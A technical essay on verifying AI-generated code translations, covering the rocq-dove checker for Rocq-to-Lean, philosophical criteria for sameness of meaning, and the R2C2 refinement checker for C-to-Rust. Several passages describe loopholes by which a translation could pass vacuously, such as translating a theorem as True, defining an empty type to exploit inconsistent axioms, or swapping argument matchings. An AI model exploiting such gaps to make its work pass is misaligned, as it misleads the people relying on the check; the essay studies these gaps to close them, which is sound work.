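Some statements are about an unspecified type T, such as "f(t) = 0 for every t in T". Applying one of these statements to two related types gives two propositions, which should agree. They can disagree under the older translation for Rocq, because it relates even `True` and `False`. Programmers can get around this by writing the statement as a function that returns a Boolean, because related Booleans are equal. But this only works for properties that a program can decide, so it doesn't work for observational equivalence of programs, for instance.

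Anand and Morrisett's version requires related propositions to imply each other, and it also requires every proof of one to be related to every proof of the other. This new requirement saves work when an interface contains proofs. For example, a semigroup is a type with an associative operation, and its definition in Rocq may include a proof of associativity. Matching two semigroups then involves matching those proofs too. One of the two researchers had spent several hours proving one such match, which the new requirement makes trivial.

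To guarantee that the propositions imply each other, the translation may need more from the relation between the two versions of T. Three of their examples need different amounts:

| Statement | What the relation must satisfy |
|---|---|
| f(a) = f(b), where f takes elements of T to numbers | Nothing further |
| f(t) = 0 for every t in T | Every element on each side has a match |
| f(n) = f(n + 2) for every number n, where f takes numbers to elements of T | No element matches two different elements |

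The queue relation breaks both conditions, so statements of the last two kinds can change truth value. For the second statement in the table, suppose the source's f returns 0 for every list, and the target's f returns 0 for every pair that the module can produce but 1 for the unmatched pair ([2], []). The two functions are related, because they agree on all matching inputs. But "f(t) = 0 for every t" is true of the source and false of the target.

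For the last statement in the table, let the source's f always return [1, 2, 3]. Let the target's f return ([1], [3, 2]) for 0 and 1, and ([1, 2], [3]) for every larger number. All these outputs match [1, 2, 3], so the functions are related. The source's f satisfies f(n) = f(n + 2) for every n, but the target's f does not at n = 0.

A relation that meets both conditions is an isomorphism. Anand and Morrisett also prove that any method that covers every statement needs the types to be isomorphic. Suppose a tool could show, for two types U and V and any property P, that P(U) and P(V) imply each other. Let P(X) be "U is isomorphic to X". P(U) is true, so P(V) is true, which means U and V are isomorphic. This result supports requiring an equivalence for any type that appears in theorem statements, at least when the theorems aren't known in advance.

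Individual statements often need less, and the translation sometimes requires more than necessary. For example, a statement might contain "for every t in T" only in a branch that is never reached, but no program can always detect that. The method also excludes some propositions that mention types of types, and it assumes proof irrelevance and that functions with equal outputs are equal. But it let Anand and Morrisett derive automatically that observational equivalence in a compiler's language doesn't depend on the names of bound variables, which was not possible with the older translation.

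None of this distinguishes one theorem from another. Any two true propositions imply each other, and the relation between their proofs can accept every pair. P(U) and P(V) have the same content only because both come from the same P. *The Marriage of Univalence and Parametricity* calls methods that work through a statement's structure "white-box" and transport along an equivalence "black-box". A checker of theorems needs the information that white-box methods use.

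### Carnap's intensional isomorphism

Philosophers came to a similar rule while trying to say when two people believe the same thing. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Rudolf Carnap called two expressions L-equivalent if the rules of the language alone guarantee that they agree. Any two theorems of arithmetic are L-equivalent, yet somebody can believe an easy one and doubt a hard one. Carnap therefore needed a stricter relation for beliefs, which he called intensional isomorphism. It requires two sentences to be built in the same way from corresponding parts that are L-equivalent (definition quoted in Rattan and Durand, *Mates and the hierarchy*, 2022).

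Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, restates the definition as a list of permitted steps. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by renaming bound variables, replacing names with L-equivalent names, and replacing predicates with L-equivalent predicates. Apart from the change of language, this is close to Theorem Labs' rule. The sentences 1 = 1 and 2 = 2 are L-equivalent but not intensionally isomorphic, because the names 1 and 2 are not L-equivalent.

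Church's objection concerns the parts. Let P(n) mean that n is less than 3, and let Q(n) mean that there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. If Fermat's Last Theorem is true, then P and Q hold for exactly the same positive whole numbers n. (Church had to assume the theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved four decades later.) In a language that has both as basic predicates, Carnap's rule allows P to replace Q. "Some number satisfies Q but not P" then becomes "some number satisfies P but not P". The second sentence contradicts itself, so someone who doubts Fermat's theorem could believe the first without believing the second.

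This objection fully applies to a translation checker. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement "every number that satisfies Q satisfies P". If the checker treats Q as a part, a translator may translate Q as P, and the theorem becomes "every number that satisfies P satisfies P", which has a one-line proof. The translator has to prove that P and Q agree, which is as hard as proving Fermat's theorem. But when the source is a library of proved theorems, that proof may already exist.

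How much harm this does depends on the use. P and Q are equal predicates in Lean, so the replacement doesn't change which statements are true, but it destroys the record of what somebody proved. It would also ruin a test set. Theorem Labs proposes its translated statements as a benchmark for AI systems that prove theorems, and a hard problem that had become "P implies P" would be too trivial to measure their ability.

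Church proposed replacing L-equivalence with synonymy, which the rules of the language would have to specify. He also allowed steps that replace a defined term with its definition, or the reverse, and called the result synonymous isomorphism. A checker can adopt both changes. Unfolding Q gives exponentiation, addition, equality and "there exist", each with its own condition, and "less than 3" is not assembled from their translations. Unfolding also helps when the target library lacks a term used in the source, for example when the source says "a divides b" and the target says "there is a k such that b = a × k". Church's steps permit this change, but Carnap's don't, because the two sentences differ in structure.

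### Mates's objection

Benson Mates argued in 1950 that every such criterion is too lenient. Church illustrates the argument with two sentences about a Roman consul:

- D: Marius's seventh term as consul lasted less than a fortnight.
- D′: Marius's seventh term as consul lasted less than a period of fourteen days.

Suppose "fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days" are synonyms. Let D be a sentence containing "fortnight", and let D′ be the same sentence with "a period of fourteen days" in its place. Nobody doubts that whoever believes D believes D, but a philosopher might well doubt that whoever believes D believes D′. Replacing the last D with D′ in "nobody doubts that whoever believes D believes D" therefore turns a true sentence into a false one. Mates added that the argument works against any account of synonymy. As Rattan and Durand explain, Hilary Putnam used "Greeks" and "Hellenes"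 to show that if one accepts the argument, no two different words are synonyms.

Church replied by translating the example into German, which has no single word for a fortnight. D and D′ have the same German translation, so "Mates doubts that whoever believes D believes D′, but does not doubt that whoever believes D believes D" becomes a contradiction in German. Church inferred that the real doubt is about English words, namely whether everyone who fits a description containing "fortnight" also fits the one containing "a period of fourteen days".

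Philosophers still disagree about this reply. Tyler Burge objected that obvious truths about what words mean connect the doubt about words with the doubt about Marius. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the objection because a person may not know those truths about the word. Rattan and Durand suggest instead that synonymy comes in several degrees of strength, since two words can share their ordinary meaning and still differ in a higher-order one, which matters when one belief report contains another.

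A checker can mostly avoid this dispute. Mates's argument depends on contexts like "nobody doubts that", where replacing a sentence with another that has the same meaning can change whether the whole statement is true. Lean's logic has no such contexts, since equal propositions can replace each other in every statement. The argument therefore can't produce a counterexample among the theorems of a translated library.

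It matters more for people and programs that read the text of a statement. Lean's simplifier, for example, replaces the left side of a proved equation with the right side, so a = b and b = a have different effects although each follows from the other. In the CompCert port, later proofs used the rules that defined list membership, and a logically equivalent definition lacked those rules. A team that wants to keep building on a translated library should therefore compare such definitions rule by rule.

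## A working checker for translations from Rocq to Lean

Theorem Labs built a checker called rocq-dove, based on the rule that a translation must combine the translated parts in the same way the source combines the originals. It used the checker to produce lf-lean, a translation of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and formal proof.

Theorem Labs uses the term "task-level specification generator" for the program that derives the correctness theorem from the source. People review the generator once for all translations of the same kind, so human review doesn't grow with the amount of code. The method suits tasks where the new program should do whatever the old one did, and Theorem Labs names optimisation, parallelisation and refactoring as other candidates. The method doesn't catch bugs in the source, since a faithful translation reproduces them.

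### One definition, five stages

A function that doubles natural numbers is enough to show how the checker works. In simplified notation, the Rocq source has a type `nat` with two constructors, O for zero and S for "one more than", and a function with two rules:

```
double O     = O
double (S n) = S (S (double n))
```

The function uses `nat`, so the type has to go through the checker first. Suppose the AI has already declared a matching type in Lean and proved the two isomorphic. Let `nat′` be the Lean type brought back into Rocq, with constructors `O′` and `S′`. The isomorphism includes a function `to` that sends `O` to `O′` and `S(n)` to `S′(to(n))`.

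1. **Generating the theorem.** rocq-dove reads the source and writes the condition that any translation double′ has to meet: for all n and n′, if to(n) = n′, then to(double(n)) = double′(n′). The translation doesn't exist yet, so the full specification asks for a pair, consisting of a translation and a proof that it meets the condition.
2. **Translating.** The AI writes the function in Lean. It may copy the two rules or, for example, define the double of n as n + n.
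3. **Returning to Rocq.** Lean compiles the file, a tool called lean4export writes the compiled definitions out as text, and Gaëtan Gilbert's rocq-lean-import rebuilds them in Rocq. If the AI copied the two rules, they come back in a different form, because Lean replaces recursive definitions with calls to a general-purpose function called a recursor. The recursor takes a result for zero and a rule for getting from the result for n to the result for n + 1. Here the result for zero is O′, and the rule is to apply S′ twice.
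4. **Proving the match.** The AI proves the condition in Rocq by induction on n. For O, both sides are O′. For S(n), the definitions of double and to turn to(double(S(n))) into S′(S′(to(double(n)))). By the induction hypothesis this equals S′(S′(double′(to(n)))), which is what the recursor computes for double′(to(S(n))).
5. **Grading.** A separate program checks the proof and accepts or rejects the pair.

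If the AI had written a function that adds 2, its output would have been correct only for the input 2. At zero, the condition would require O′ = S′(S′(O′)), which is false, so the AI could not have finished the proof. After a rejection, the AI can revise the translation or the proof and try again.

People still have to trust the generator, the grader and the import tools. If the importer changed a definition while bringing it into Rocq, the proof would be about a different function from the one Lean runs. Importing can also be slow. *Alpha Announcement*, the forum post that introduced an early version of the importer, reports that Lean's standard library eventually passed in under five minutes. A run on Mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library, skipped 11,867 of 66,400 entries, even with some of Rocq's checks turned off. That run used an older version of Lean, and textbook exercises give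 the importer much less to process.

### The grader's four checks

The grader accepts a pair only if:

- the proof is valid
- it proves the theorem that rocq-dove generated, and not some other one
- it uses no additional unsupported assumptions
- the translation doesn't fill in, inconsistently, anything that the source deliberately leaves abstract.

Theorem Labs mentions the fourth check only in a footnote, describing it as usually irrelevant but sometimes essential. Its example is a source that declares a type R and assumes as axioms that R is a complete ordered field, rather than constructing the real numbers. These axioms imply that R has elements such as 0 and 1.

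Suppose the translator defines R′ in Lean as the empty type but keeps the axioms. One axiom provides an element 0 of R′, but R′ has no elements by definition. The translator can use this contradiction to prove that R is isomorphic to R′, along with every other match that rocq-dove requires, and could replace the rest of the library with anything.

The other three checks could all pass, because the proofs are valid, they prove the required theorems, and every axiom in the target has a counterpart in the source. The fault comes from combining those axioms with a definition that the source doesn't contain.

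The simplest safeguard is to require that whatever is abstract in the source stays abstract in the target. This is stricter than necessary, because a translator could construct the real numbers properly and prove the axioms as theorems. But no program can decide in general whether a set of axioms is consistent, so a more lenient check needs other evidence, such as proofs of the axioms. The exploit is impossible in a project that adds no axioms of its own. In the CompCert port, Wang and colleagues traced the assumptions behind 75,348 declarations and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

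### Two kinds of proposition

Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as the same, a rule called proof irrelevance, and this complicates importing a Lean theorem back into Rocq. Rocq's ordinary propositions belong to a universe called Prop, which lacks this rule. The importer therefore puts Lean's propositions in SProp, a second universe of "strict" propositions for which Rocq's kernel does apply the rule. Rocq's manual still describes SProp as experimental.

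A source theorem P is therefore in Prop and its translation P′ is in SProp, which makes an isomorphism hard to prove for two reasons. First, converting a proof x of P into a proof of P′ and back must give x again, but the kernel treats all proofs of P′ as equal, so the conversion loses which proof x was. Second, the conversion back may be impossible. According to the manual, proofs of most strict propositions can only be used to prove other strict propositions. For example, Rocq does not allow a case split on a strict proof of "A or B" to prove an ordinary proposition.

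Theorem Labs avoids both problems by adding the axiom Prop = SProp, which lets proofs move between the two universes and makes all proofs of an ordinary proposition equal. Theorem Labs considers the axiom consistent with software verification projects. CompCert provides some support for this, since its Rocq source already assumes that any two proofs of a proposition are equal. The axiom would be unsafe for a source that assumes univalence for Rocq's standard equality, because univalence conflicts with proof irrelevance.

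### How rocq-dove compares whole theorems

For a function such as double, the generated condition covers every input. A complete theorem, such as "for all n, double(n) = n + n", has no inputs left to vary. A checker could compare such a theorem with its translation in two ways.

The checker could build the target statement itself from the verified translations of "for all", equality, double and addition, and require the Lean theorem to have that statement. The kernel would compare the two by definitional equality, so a theorem stating `True` would fail. Alternatively, the checker could require only a proof that the source and target statements are isomorphic, in which case `True` would pass.

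The published descriptions suggest the first design but do not confirm it. Theorem Labs gives `True` as an example of what a checker should reject, and presents its rule for type-level functions as the remedy. Gross describes the specification as a Rocq module type, which is a list of components that a translation must supply, and says that it uses "roughly the relational lifting of isomorphism along type formers". Neither account shows the theorem that rocq-dove generates for a complete statement. A rule for the parts affects such a statement only if the generated theorem also requires the target to be built from those parts.

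The difference also affects axioms. If provable isomorphism were enough, a translator could turn a source axiom into the axiom `False` and then use `False` to prove that the two are isomorphic. The fourth check would have to catch this.

Anyone who wants to reuse the design can settle the matter by submitting `True` as the translation of a proved theorem, together with the proof of isomorphism that ignores its premises, and seeing whether the grader accepts it. They can also check exactly what the Rocq proofs prove about complete theorems, since the lf-lean repository is public on GitHub, where the company uses the name Theorem.

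### Translating a textbook

More than 90 per cent of the statements in *Logical Foundations* depend on earlier ones, and one has 61 dependencies. When models had to translate a statement together with all its dependencies, they never succeeded with more than nine. The developers therefore gave the models translations of the dependencies that had already passed the checker, so each task added only one new statement.

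A mixture of AI models translated and verified 1,237 of the 1,276 statements (97 per cent) without human help. Six of the other 39 were difficult and blocked the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33. The task covered the statements of theorems but not their proofs, which don't affect the rest of the book.

The length of the new code was the best predictor of difficulty. Theorem Labs rated 79 per cent of statements with 8 to 13 lines of new code as easy, but only 13 per cent of those with 17 to 19 lines and none with 20 or more. The ratings reflect how much computing the models needed and did not come from a controlled experiment. Still, they suggest that ordinary software, where definitions of 20 lines are common, would be much harder.

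The figures of 25,000 lines of Lean and 215,000 lines of proof, for about 6,000 lines of Rocq, are estimates scaled down from a larger dataset. The published files contain 3,018 translations of the 1,276 statements, with 59,868 lines of Lean and 505,000 lines of proof. Theorem Labs multiplied these line counts by 1,276/3,018 and calls the results low estimates, because the duplicates are mostly of simpler statements. The models wrote about 1.5 million lines of Lean and 7 million lines of Rocq proof in total, including failed attempts.

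The comparison with human labour is much less certain. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed three months for the translation and two and a half years for the proofs, and claims to have sped up verification more than 350 times. For the translation, it assumed that a programmer writes 100,000 lines a year. It based the estimate for the proofs on a median of 2,558 verified lines per person-year in earlier projects, such as CompCert and the seL4 operating system kernel.

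That median counts lines of the program being verified, not lines of proof. Theorem Labs writes as though it had applied the rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but this would give 84 years. Dividing the 6,000 source lines by 2,558 gives 2.3 years, which is close to the published figure, and using the 25,000 lines of Lean gives almost ten. The earlier projects also verified software that was much more complicated than a textbook. The 15 hours cover only the six difficult statements and leave out the work of building rocq-dove and running the models, so they are a fair guide to the human time needed to translate another book of this kind, but not the first one.

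### Strict checking and natural Lean

Gross says the Lean is non-idiomatic because the test's strictness pushes the models to copy the structure of the Rocq source, and calls this a "very big" caveat.

The double function shows where the pressure to copy comes from. If the Lean version copies the two rules, the proof is a short induction. If it uses n + n, the AI also has to prove that (n + 1) + (n + 1) is two more than n + n. Both versions can pass, but copying is less work. The difference grows with larger redesigns, and a model that gets credit only for finished proofs gets no additional credit for the extra work.

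The Lean text is four times as long as the source. Theorem Labs suspects this is because it was easier for the models to redefine standard types than to reuse those in Lean's library, and because they often used long names and awkward constructions to match the Rocq source exactly. Redefining types also has a practical drawback, because theorems in Lean's library about its own natural numbers do not apply directly to a new copy of them.

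When Gross announced the translation on a Lean forum, Bas Spitters called it "great progress" and asked whether the method could help port other projects, such as Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. Gross thought the method should extend to other code and said the team was looking at Flocq, a library for floating-point arithmetic.

The maintainers of CSLib, a computer science library for Lean, were more cautious about AI ports in general. Spitters (2026), in *Porting from rocq*, suggested that CSLib draw on Rocq's much larger collection. Chris Henson, a maintainer speaking only for himself, welcomed ports that were idiomatic and "not fully AI translated". He saw the point of porting as learning how Lean's tools change the way a development should be written, and he thought a large AI port skips that work. Spitters asked how anyone could justify porting several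 hundred thousand lines without assistance. Fabrizio Montesi added that some ports need a redesign to fit CSLib and Mathlib.

The textbook's team is writing a Lean edition, *Software Foundations in Lean*, which was still in alpha testing in 2026. It includes exercises and solutions meant to show well-engineered proofs, whereas lf-lean has only the statements. The team's edition is probably better for a student learning Lean. lf-lean is more useful as a test set for AI provers, where unidiomatic code matters less, provided the translation preserved the statements' content.

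### How other projects judged their translations

Most other projects have no proof that source and target match. In *MiniF2F in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues used language models to translate 488 competition problems into Rocq, and combined machine checking with expert review. The models received each problem in English, Lean and Isabelle. The researchers started with simple prompts, moved on to conversations in which the model received Rocq's error messages, and obtained 478 translations. Experts read 150 of them and found three errors. If those 150 were typical, about ten of the 478 are wrong, and the errors in the unread translations have not been identified.

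Without such a review, acceptance by the target system is weak evidence that a translation preserves meaning. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five models on translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, giving each model one attempt and no error messages. The target system accepted the best model's statements in 29.1 per cent of cases and its complete proofs in 10.5 per cent. For competition problems translated into Lean, *ITPEval* also used BEq, a restricted proof search, to compare each accepted statement with an existing Lean version. Of 322 statements, 174 passed. The other 148 either changed the meaning or needed a proof that the search could not find.

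Another approach is to score statements and proofs separately. *Lean2Isabelle* describes a system that predicts the Isabelle statement and then writes a proof for it. On one set of problems, 86.0 per cent of the predicted statements counted as equivalent to the reference. When the system received a verified statement, 54.3 per cent of its complete translations passed, compared with 39.1 per cent when it used its own predictions. With the verified statement but no Lean input, 45.3 per cent still passed, so the system can often find a proof without seeing the original. This is harmless if the statement is right, because any valid proof will do.

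*Babel-formal* (Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau) avoids most of the problem by starting from files whose contents already correspond in Lean and Rocq. The benchmark has 14 such files with 117 lemmas, and the task is to translate the proofs. One method gives a language model the original proof script. The other gives it the proof term, which looks similar in both systems when the surrounding definitions correspond, and the model turns this into a script for the target system. A model can learn to do this from terms and scripts in a single system, without a collection of matched proofs. The two methods together solved more than either did alone. A machine can check the results only because somebody aligned the statements beforehand.

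The CompCert port suggests a way to compare less code. CompCert's main theorem relates the behaviour of C programs to the behaviour of the assembly code the compiler produces. Wang and colleagues point out that if the Lean definitions of C and assembly match the originals, the theorem gives the same guarantee however the agents translated the intermediate languages. A team that wanted only a correct compiler could therefore limit an isomorphism proof to those two definitions and everything they depend on, including the memory model and machine arithmetic. The rest of the 149,038 lines of Rocq would need comparing only if other people wanted to build on them.

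## One direction or two: checking C translated to Rust

CompCert's main theorem guarantees that the compiled program does only what the C program allows. This is weaker than equivalence, because the C program may also allow behaviors that the compiled program never shows. The one-way relation is called refinement, and it also suits translations from C to Rust.

### Sets of behaviours

A behaviour is a record of what an observer sees in one run of a program, including its inputs, its outputs and how it ends. The target refines the source if every behaviour of the target is also a behaviour of the source:

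Beh(target) ⊆ Beh(source)

Two-way equivalence requires the source and the translation to have the same set of possible behaviours. Leroy calls this "too strong to be usable" in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, partly because C leaves some choices, such as the order of evaluation, to the compiler. Suppose f prints "a" and g prints "b". Evaluating f() + g() in C may print "ab" or "ba". Rust evaluates from left to right, so the translation always prints "ab". This is an acceptable translation, even though it has only one of the source's two behaviours.

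Undefined behaviour causes more trouble. This is C's term for operations on which the language standard places no requirements, such as reading past the end of an array or adding 1 to the largest signed integer. Compilers may assume these operations never happen and generate any code for the case where they do. Kim and colleagues express this by giving a program every possible behaviour once it does something undefined.

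A C function that returns x + 1 for a signed 32-bit number x can only return 6 when x is 5. When x is 2,147,483,647, the function has every behaviour, because the addition overflows and C leaves signed overflow undefined. A Rust version that panics (stops with an error) on this input refines the C function, and so does one that wraps around to −2,147,483,648. Neither is equivalent to it, because no safe Rust program has every behaviour. A checker that required equivalence would reject every safe translation of a C program with a reachable memory bug, even though removing such bugs is the main reason to move to Rust.

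Refinement still preserves the guarantees users rely on. If every behaviour of the source meets a specification, so does every behaviour of the target, because every behaviour of the target is also a behaviour of the source.

### Proving the translator or checking the translation

Compiler researchers developed two ways to establish refinement. One is to prove once that the compiler is correct for all programs, as CompCert's developers did. The other is to check each output, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in *Translation Validation* (1998) because every revision of a proved compiler means redoing the proof. After each run, their analyser compares the output with the source and produces either a counterexample or a proof script that a very simple program then checks. CompCert combines the two methods by letting unproved code assign variables to processor registers and checking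 the result with a small proved program. Leroy shows that this is as safe as proving the assignment code itself. Only the second method is realistic for AI translators, since nobody knows how to prove a language model correct.

### Empty matches under refinement

Set inclusion holds trivially at both extremes. The set of all behaviours includes every other set, and every set includes the empty one.

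Any program refines a source whose behaviour is undefined on every input. The source's author can cause this, though a translator cannot if the source is fixed. Kim and colleagues removed two programs from their benchmark because some branches lacked a return statement, and almost any translation could have passed on those branches. The people who formalise C can also cause it by classifying too many operations as undefined. An easy safeguard is to run the source on a few ordinary inputs in an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour.

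At the other extreme, a target with no behaviours refines every source. Real programs always do something, even if they only run forever, but a definition of behaviour may leave it out. If behaviours included only runs that return a value, a Rust program that looped forever would have none and would pass as a translation of any program. CRIS, the framework that Kim and colleagues use, also records runs that never end and runs that abort. But it still has an event for "no behaviour", which occurs when a library function cannot meet its specification. If the specification of Rust's sort function required something impossible, every program that called the function would have no behaviours after the call. Users have to trust these specifications, which the tool's developers write.

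A filter on inputs can also make the theorem trivially true. Many C functions work only for some inputs, such as positive numbers, so a checker needs a filter to exclude the rest. If the filter rejects every input, both programs do nothing and the proof is trivial. In Kim and colleagues' tool, the user picks each restriction from a short list, such as "nonempty list" or "nonzero integer", and the AI agent that writes the proof cannot change it. Kim and colleagues think allowing arbitrary conditions would be easy, but it would let a user write a condition that no input meets. Giving the checker one accepted input would rule that out.

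The definition in *Translation Validation* also has a gap in what counts as visible. It requires only that some mapping from the target's states to the source's visible states works, and a mapping may mark any variable as absent at any moment. A mapping that marked every variable absent throughout would turn every run into a series of idle steps. The paper's example source allows idle steps, so any program with the same visible variables would refine it. The tool avoids this problem in practice because it computes the mapping from the structure of the compiled code, marking variables as present at a fixed point in each loop.

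### The theorem that R2C2 proves

Kim and colleagues' tool is called R2C2. It compiles both programs to LLVM IR and proves the middle step of this chain, where ⊑ means "refines":

Rust binary ⊑ LLVM IR from Rust ⊑ LLVM IR from C ⊑ C source

The outer steps hold if the compilers are correct. Together, the three steps show that the Rust binary refines the C source.

The two functions don't take the same kind of input. A C function may take an address and a length where its Rust translation takes a slice, which combines the two. R2C2 therefore generates a small program called a driver for each function. The driver does the following:

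1. It receives an abstract input, such as a list of integers, and records it as part of the behaviour.
2. If the input fails the filter, it stops and returns nothing.
3. Otherwise, it lays the list out in memory as the language expects and calls the function.
4. It reads the return value and any data that the function could have changed through its arguments, and converts both back to abstract values.
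5. It returns these values as the visible result.

The drivers determine what the theorem covers. A translation may change memory addresses and running time, because they are not in the result. The theorem covers only calls from the drivers, whereas contextual equivalence would cover every surrounding program.

Inside the functions, the proof has to relate different layouts of the same data. R2C2 describes each layout by the list it represents. An array of length n at address p represents the list of n elements stored in order in the cells starting at p. A Rust `Vec` consists of a capacity, an address d and a length, and it represents the same list as the array of that length at d. A C array and a `Vec` match if they represent the same list. As an exception, any Rust value of the right type may match "poison" on the C side. LLVM uses poison as the result of some invalid operations, and it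 causes undefined behaviour only when the program needs the actual value.

This is a representation relation like the one between the two queues, except that the tool's developers wrote it in advance. They supply five kinds of abstract value: lists, strings, records, two-dimensional tables and files.

An AI agent decides which C argument corresponds to which Rust argument and which kind of abstract value they share. Kim and colleagues write that the agents need not be trusted because Rocq checks the proofs. That is true of the agent that writes the proof, but not of the agent that matches the arguments, because the matching helps determine which theorem is proved. Suppose the C function takes a and b and returns a − b, while the Rust function takes them in the same order and returns b − a. If the agent pairs the first C argument with the second Rust argument, and the second with the first,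 the two drivers agree on every input and the proof succeeds. A caller that passes the arguments in the original order then gets the wrong sign. The matching is short enough for a person to read.

This risk is larger when an AI writes the conversions between data types. In *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have an AI write them for translations from Go to Rust, where a library may hide the contents of its types. Their system checks that converting a Go value to Rust and back returns the original, then tests the two functions on inputs from the project's unit tests. The round trip catches conversions that lose information, but it would miss one that swaps two fields on the way to Rust and swaps them again on the way back.

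In R2C2, a second agent writes the proof in Rocq. Most of the argument is the same for every program, and the developers proved that part in advance, so the agent has to prove only one statement about the two functions. The agent may edit only its proof files. Rocq's kernel checks the result, and the tool rejects proofs that add axioms or leave gaps.

Users still have to trust Rocq's kernel, the definitions of behaviour and refinement, the program that reads LLVM files into Rocq, the formal account of LLVM, and the models of 103 library functions and built-in LLVM operations. Proofs show that the models of the C library functions satisfy their specifications, but the developers assume that the specifications of the Rust functions are right.

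### A proof that two functions find the same duplicates

Kim and colleagues' main example is a function called `has_duplicate`, which checks whether a list of integers contains the same number twice. Both versions sort a copy of the input and check whether any two neighbours are equal. The C version stores the copy in a local array, and the Rust version uses a `Vec`. The proof works as follows, using the input [3, 1, 3] as an illustration.

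1. **Input.** Both drivers record the list and put it in memory.
2. **Copying.** The local C array and the `Vec` now both represent [3, 1, 3]. If the list is too long for the C array to fit on the stack, the C program's behaviour is undefined from here on, so there is nothing left to prove for that input.
3. **Sorting.** The C sort function takes the addresses of the start and end of the array, and the Rust one takes an address and a length. Both specifications promise a sorted rearrangement of the original list. A list of integers has only one, so both copies now represent [1, 3, 3].
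4. **Comparing neighbours.** The proof needs a fact that holds at the start of every round of the two loops. Here it is that when the C loop is at position i, the Rust loop is looking at the pair that starts at i − 1. Both therefore compare the same two elements. In the example, they compare 1 with 3 and continue, then compare 3 with 3 and stop.
5. **Returning.** The Rust program frees its `Vec`, and both functions return true. The drivers read the original list back from memory and find [3, 1, 3] on both sides.

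In the fourth step, either both loops stop with the same answer or both continue to the next round with the fact still true. Since both have made progress, we can assume that they match from the next round onwards. This reasoning, called coinduction, works for any number of rounds, including infinitely many.

The last step checks the caller's list as well as the return value. A translation that sorted the list in place would also return true, but it would fail because its driver would read back [1, 3, 3].

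### Results on 519 translations

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 C programs that an OpenAI model had translated into safe Rust. The programs average 13.3 lines, and most implement standard algorithms. R2C2 proved 486 translations correct and failed on seven that used features it doesn't support. It produced counterexamples for the other 26, but only three of these were genuine.

One of the three involves the length of a string. The C program stores the result of `strlen`, a 64-bit number, in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the program processes only three characters. The Rust program also truncates the length when it creates its array, but then goes through the whole string and panics when it tries to write past the end of the array. A string of this length takes up more than four gigabytes, so no ordinary test suite would include one.

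The other two genuine cases are a matter of policy. When memory runs out, the C function `calloc` returns a null pointer and the program continues, while Rust's `vec!` panics. Strictly, the Rust version has a behaviour that the C version lacks. But `vec!` is the normal way to allocate memory in Rust, and Kim and colleagues suggest that users who accept the difference could change the models so that allocation never fails. The theorem would then not cover what happens when memory runs out. That may be fine for a command-line tool, but a poor choice for a server meant to survive a shortage.

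The 23 false alarms come from comparing compiled programs. Twenty involve signed overflow, and three involve reading past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array. In one of the overflow cases, the C program computes `sum + 1` for a signed integer. When `sum` has the largest possible value, the behavior is undefined in C, so any translation is acceptable. Clang, the C compiler, produced an ordinary addition that wraps around, which C permits. The compiled C program then allocates a large array, while the Rust program panics. R2C2 reports a difference because both compiled programs are well defined and it cannot detect that the C source allowed both behaviors.

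A proof from R2C2 is therefore strong evidence, but a person has to check whether each counterexample is a false alarm, which is manageable when there are only 26. Comparing the C and Rust sources directly would avoid these false alarms, but no compatible formal accounts of the two languages exist yet.

Half of the translations took 13 minutes or less to check, but one with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. The largest test was a 312-line image compression library, for which the two proofs took 12.6 and 7 hours. That test also showed that the comparison can be too strict about files. R2C2 records each read as a separate event, so a translation that reads a file in one call would fail if the C program reads the same data in several calls.

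### Checks that stop at a bound

Earlier tools look for differences within a limited set of runs. Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, define equivalence as identical outputs and no crashes, for all inputs. Their tool first produces a trusted but unreadable Rust version of the source by compiling it to WebAssembly, a low-level language, and converting the result to Rust by fixed rules. It then compares the AI's readable version with this one in up to three stages:

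- **Random testing** runs both versions on random inputs until time runs out.
- **Bounded model checking** treats the inputs as unknowns and covers every run in which no loop goes round more than a fixed number of times.
- **Full model checking** raises that number until the tool can show that no run exceeds it.

Even the last stage checks lists only up to the length of the list in a sample call. With Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, only 15 of about 500 C programs passed this stage within the two-minute limit.

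*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each result. It then represents each formula as a graph and counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. If no changes are needed, the formulas are the same. But two formulas can be equal for every input and still have different graphs, as x × (y + 1) and x × y + x do. Bai and Palit chose graphs over an automatic solver to keep the tool simple.

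The method can still find errors that tests miss. In one example, a C function decodes a character. If the text is invalid, the function returns −1 and stores the text's first byte in a variable supplied by the caller. For the bytes C2 and 41, the C function stores C2 but the Rust translation stores 02. Both return −1, and the library's own tests check only the return value in this case.

Kim and colleagues ran both tools on their 519 translations, with these results:

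| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct, and none was genuine. In 65 cases VERT had used invalid inputs, such as an array paired with the wrong length. Another 23 came from errors in preparing the programs, such as replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones. In the remaining 32, the translation panicked where the C program's behaviour is undefined. A good Rust translation should do this, but VERT rejected these translations because it requires equal outputs instead of refinement.

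Neither tool produced a valid counterexample for any of the three real differences. In this comparison, VERT checked at most 14 iterations of each loop, while the `strlen` error appears only with strings of more than four billion characters. Each tool also accepted five of the 23 translations for which R2C2 had raised a false alarm. These verdicts were right only because the tools never tried the extreme inputs on which the compiled programs differ.

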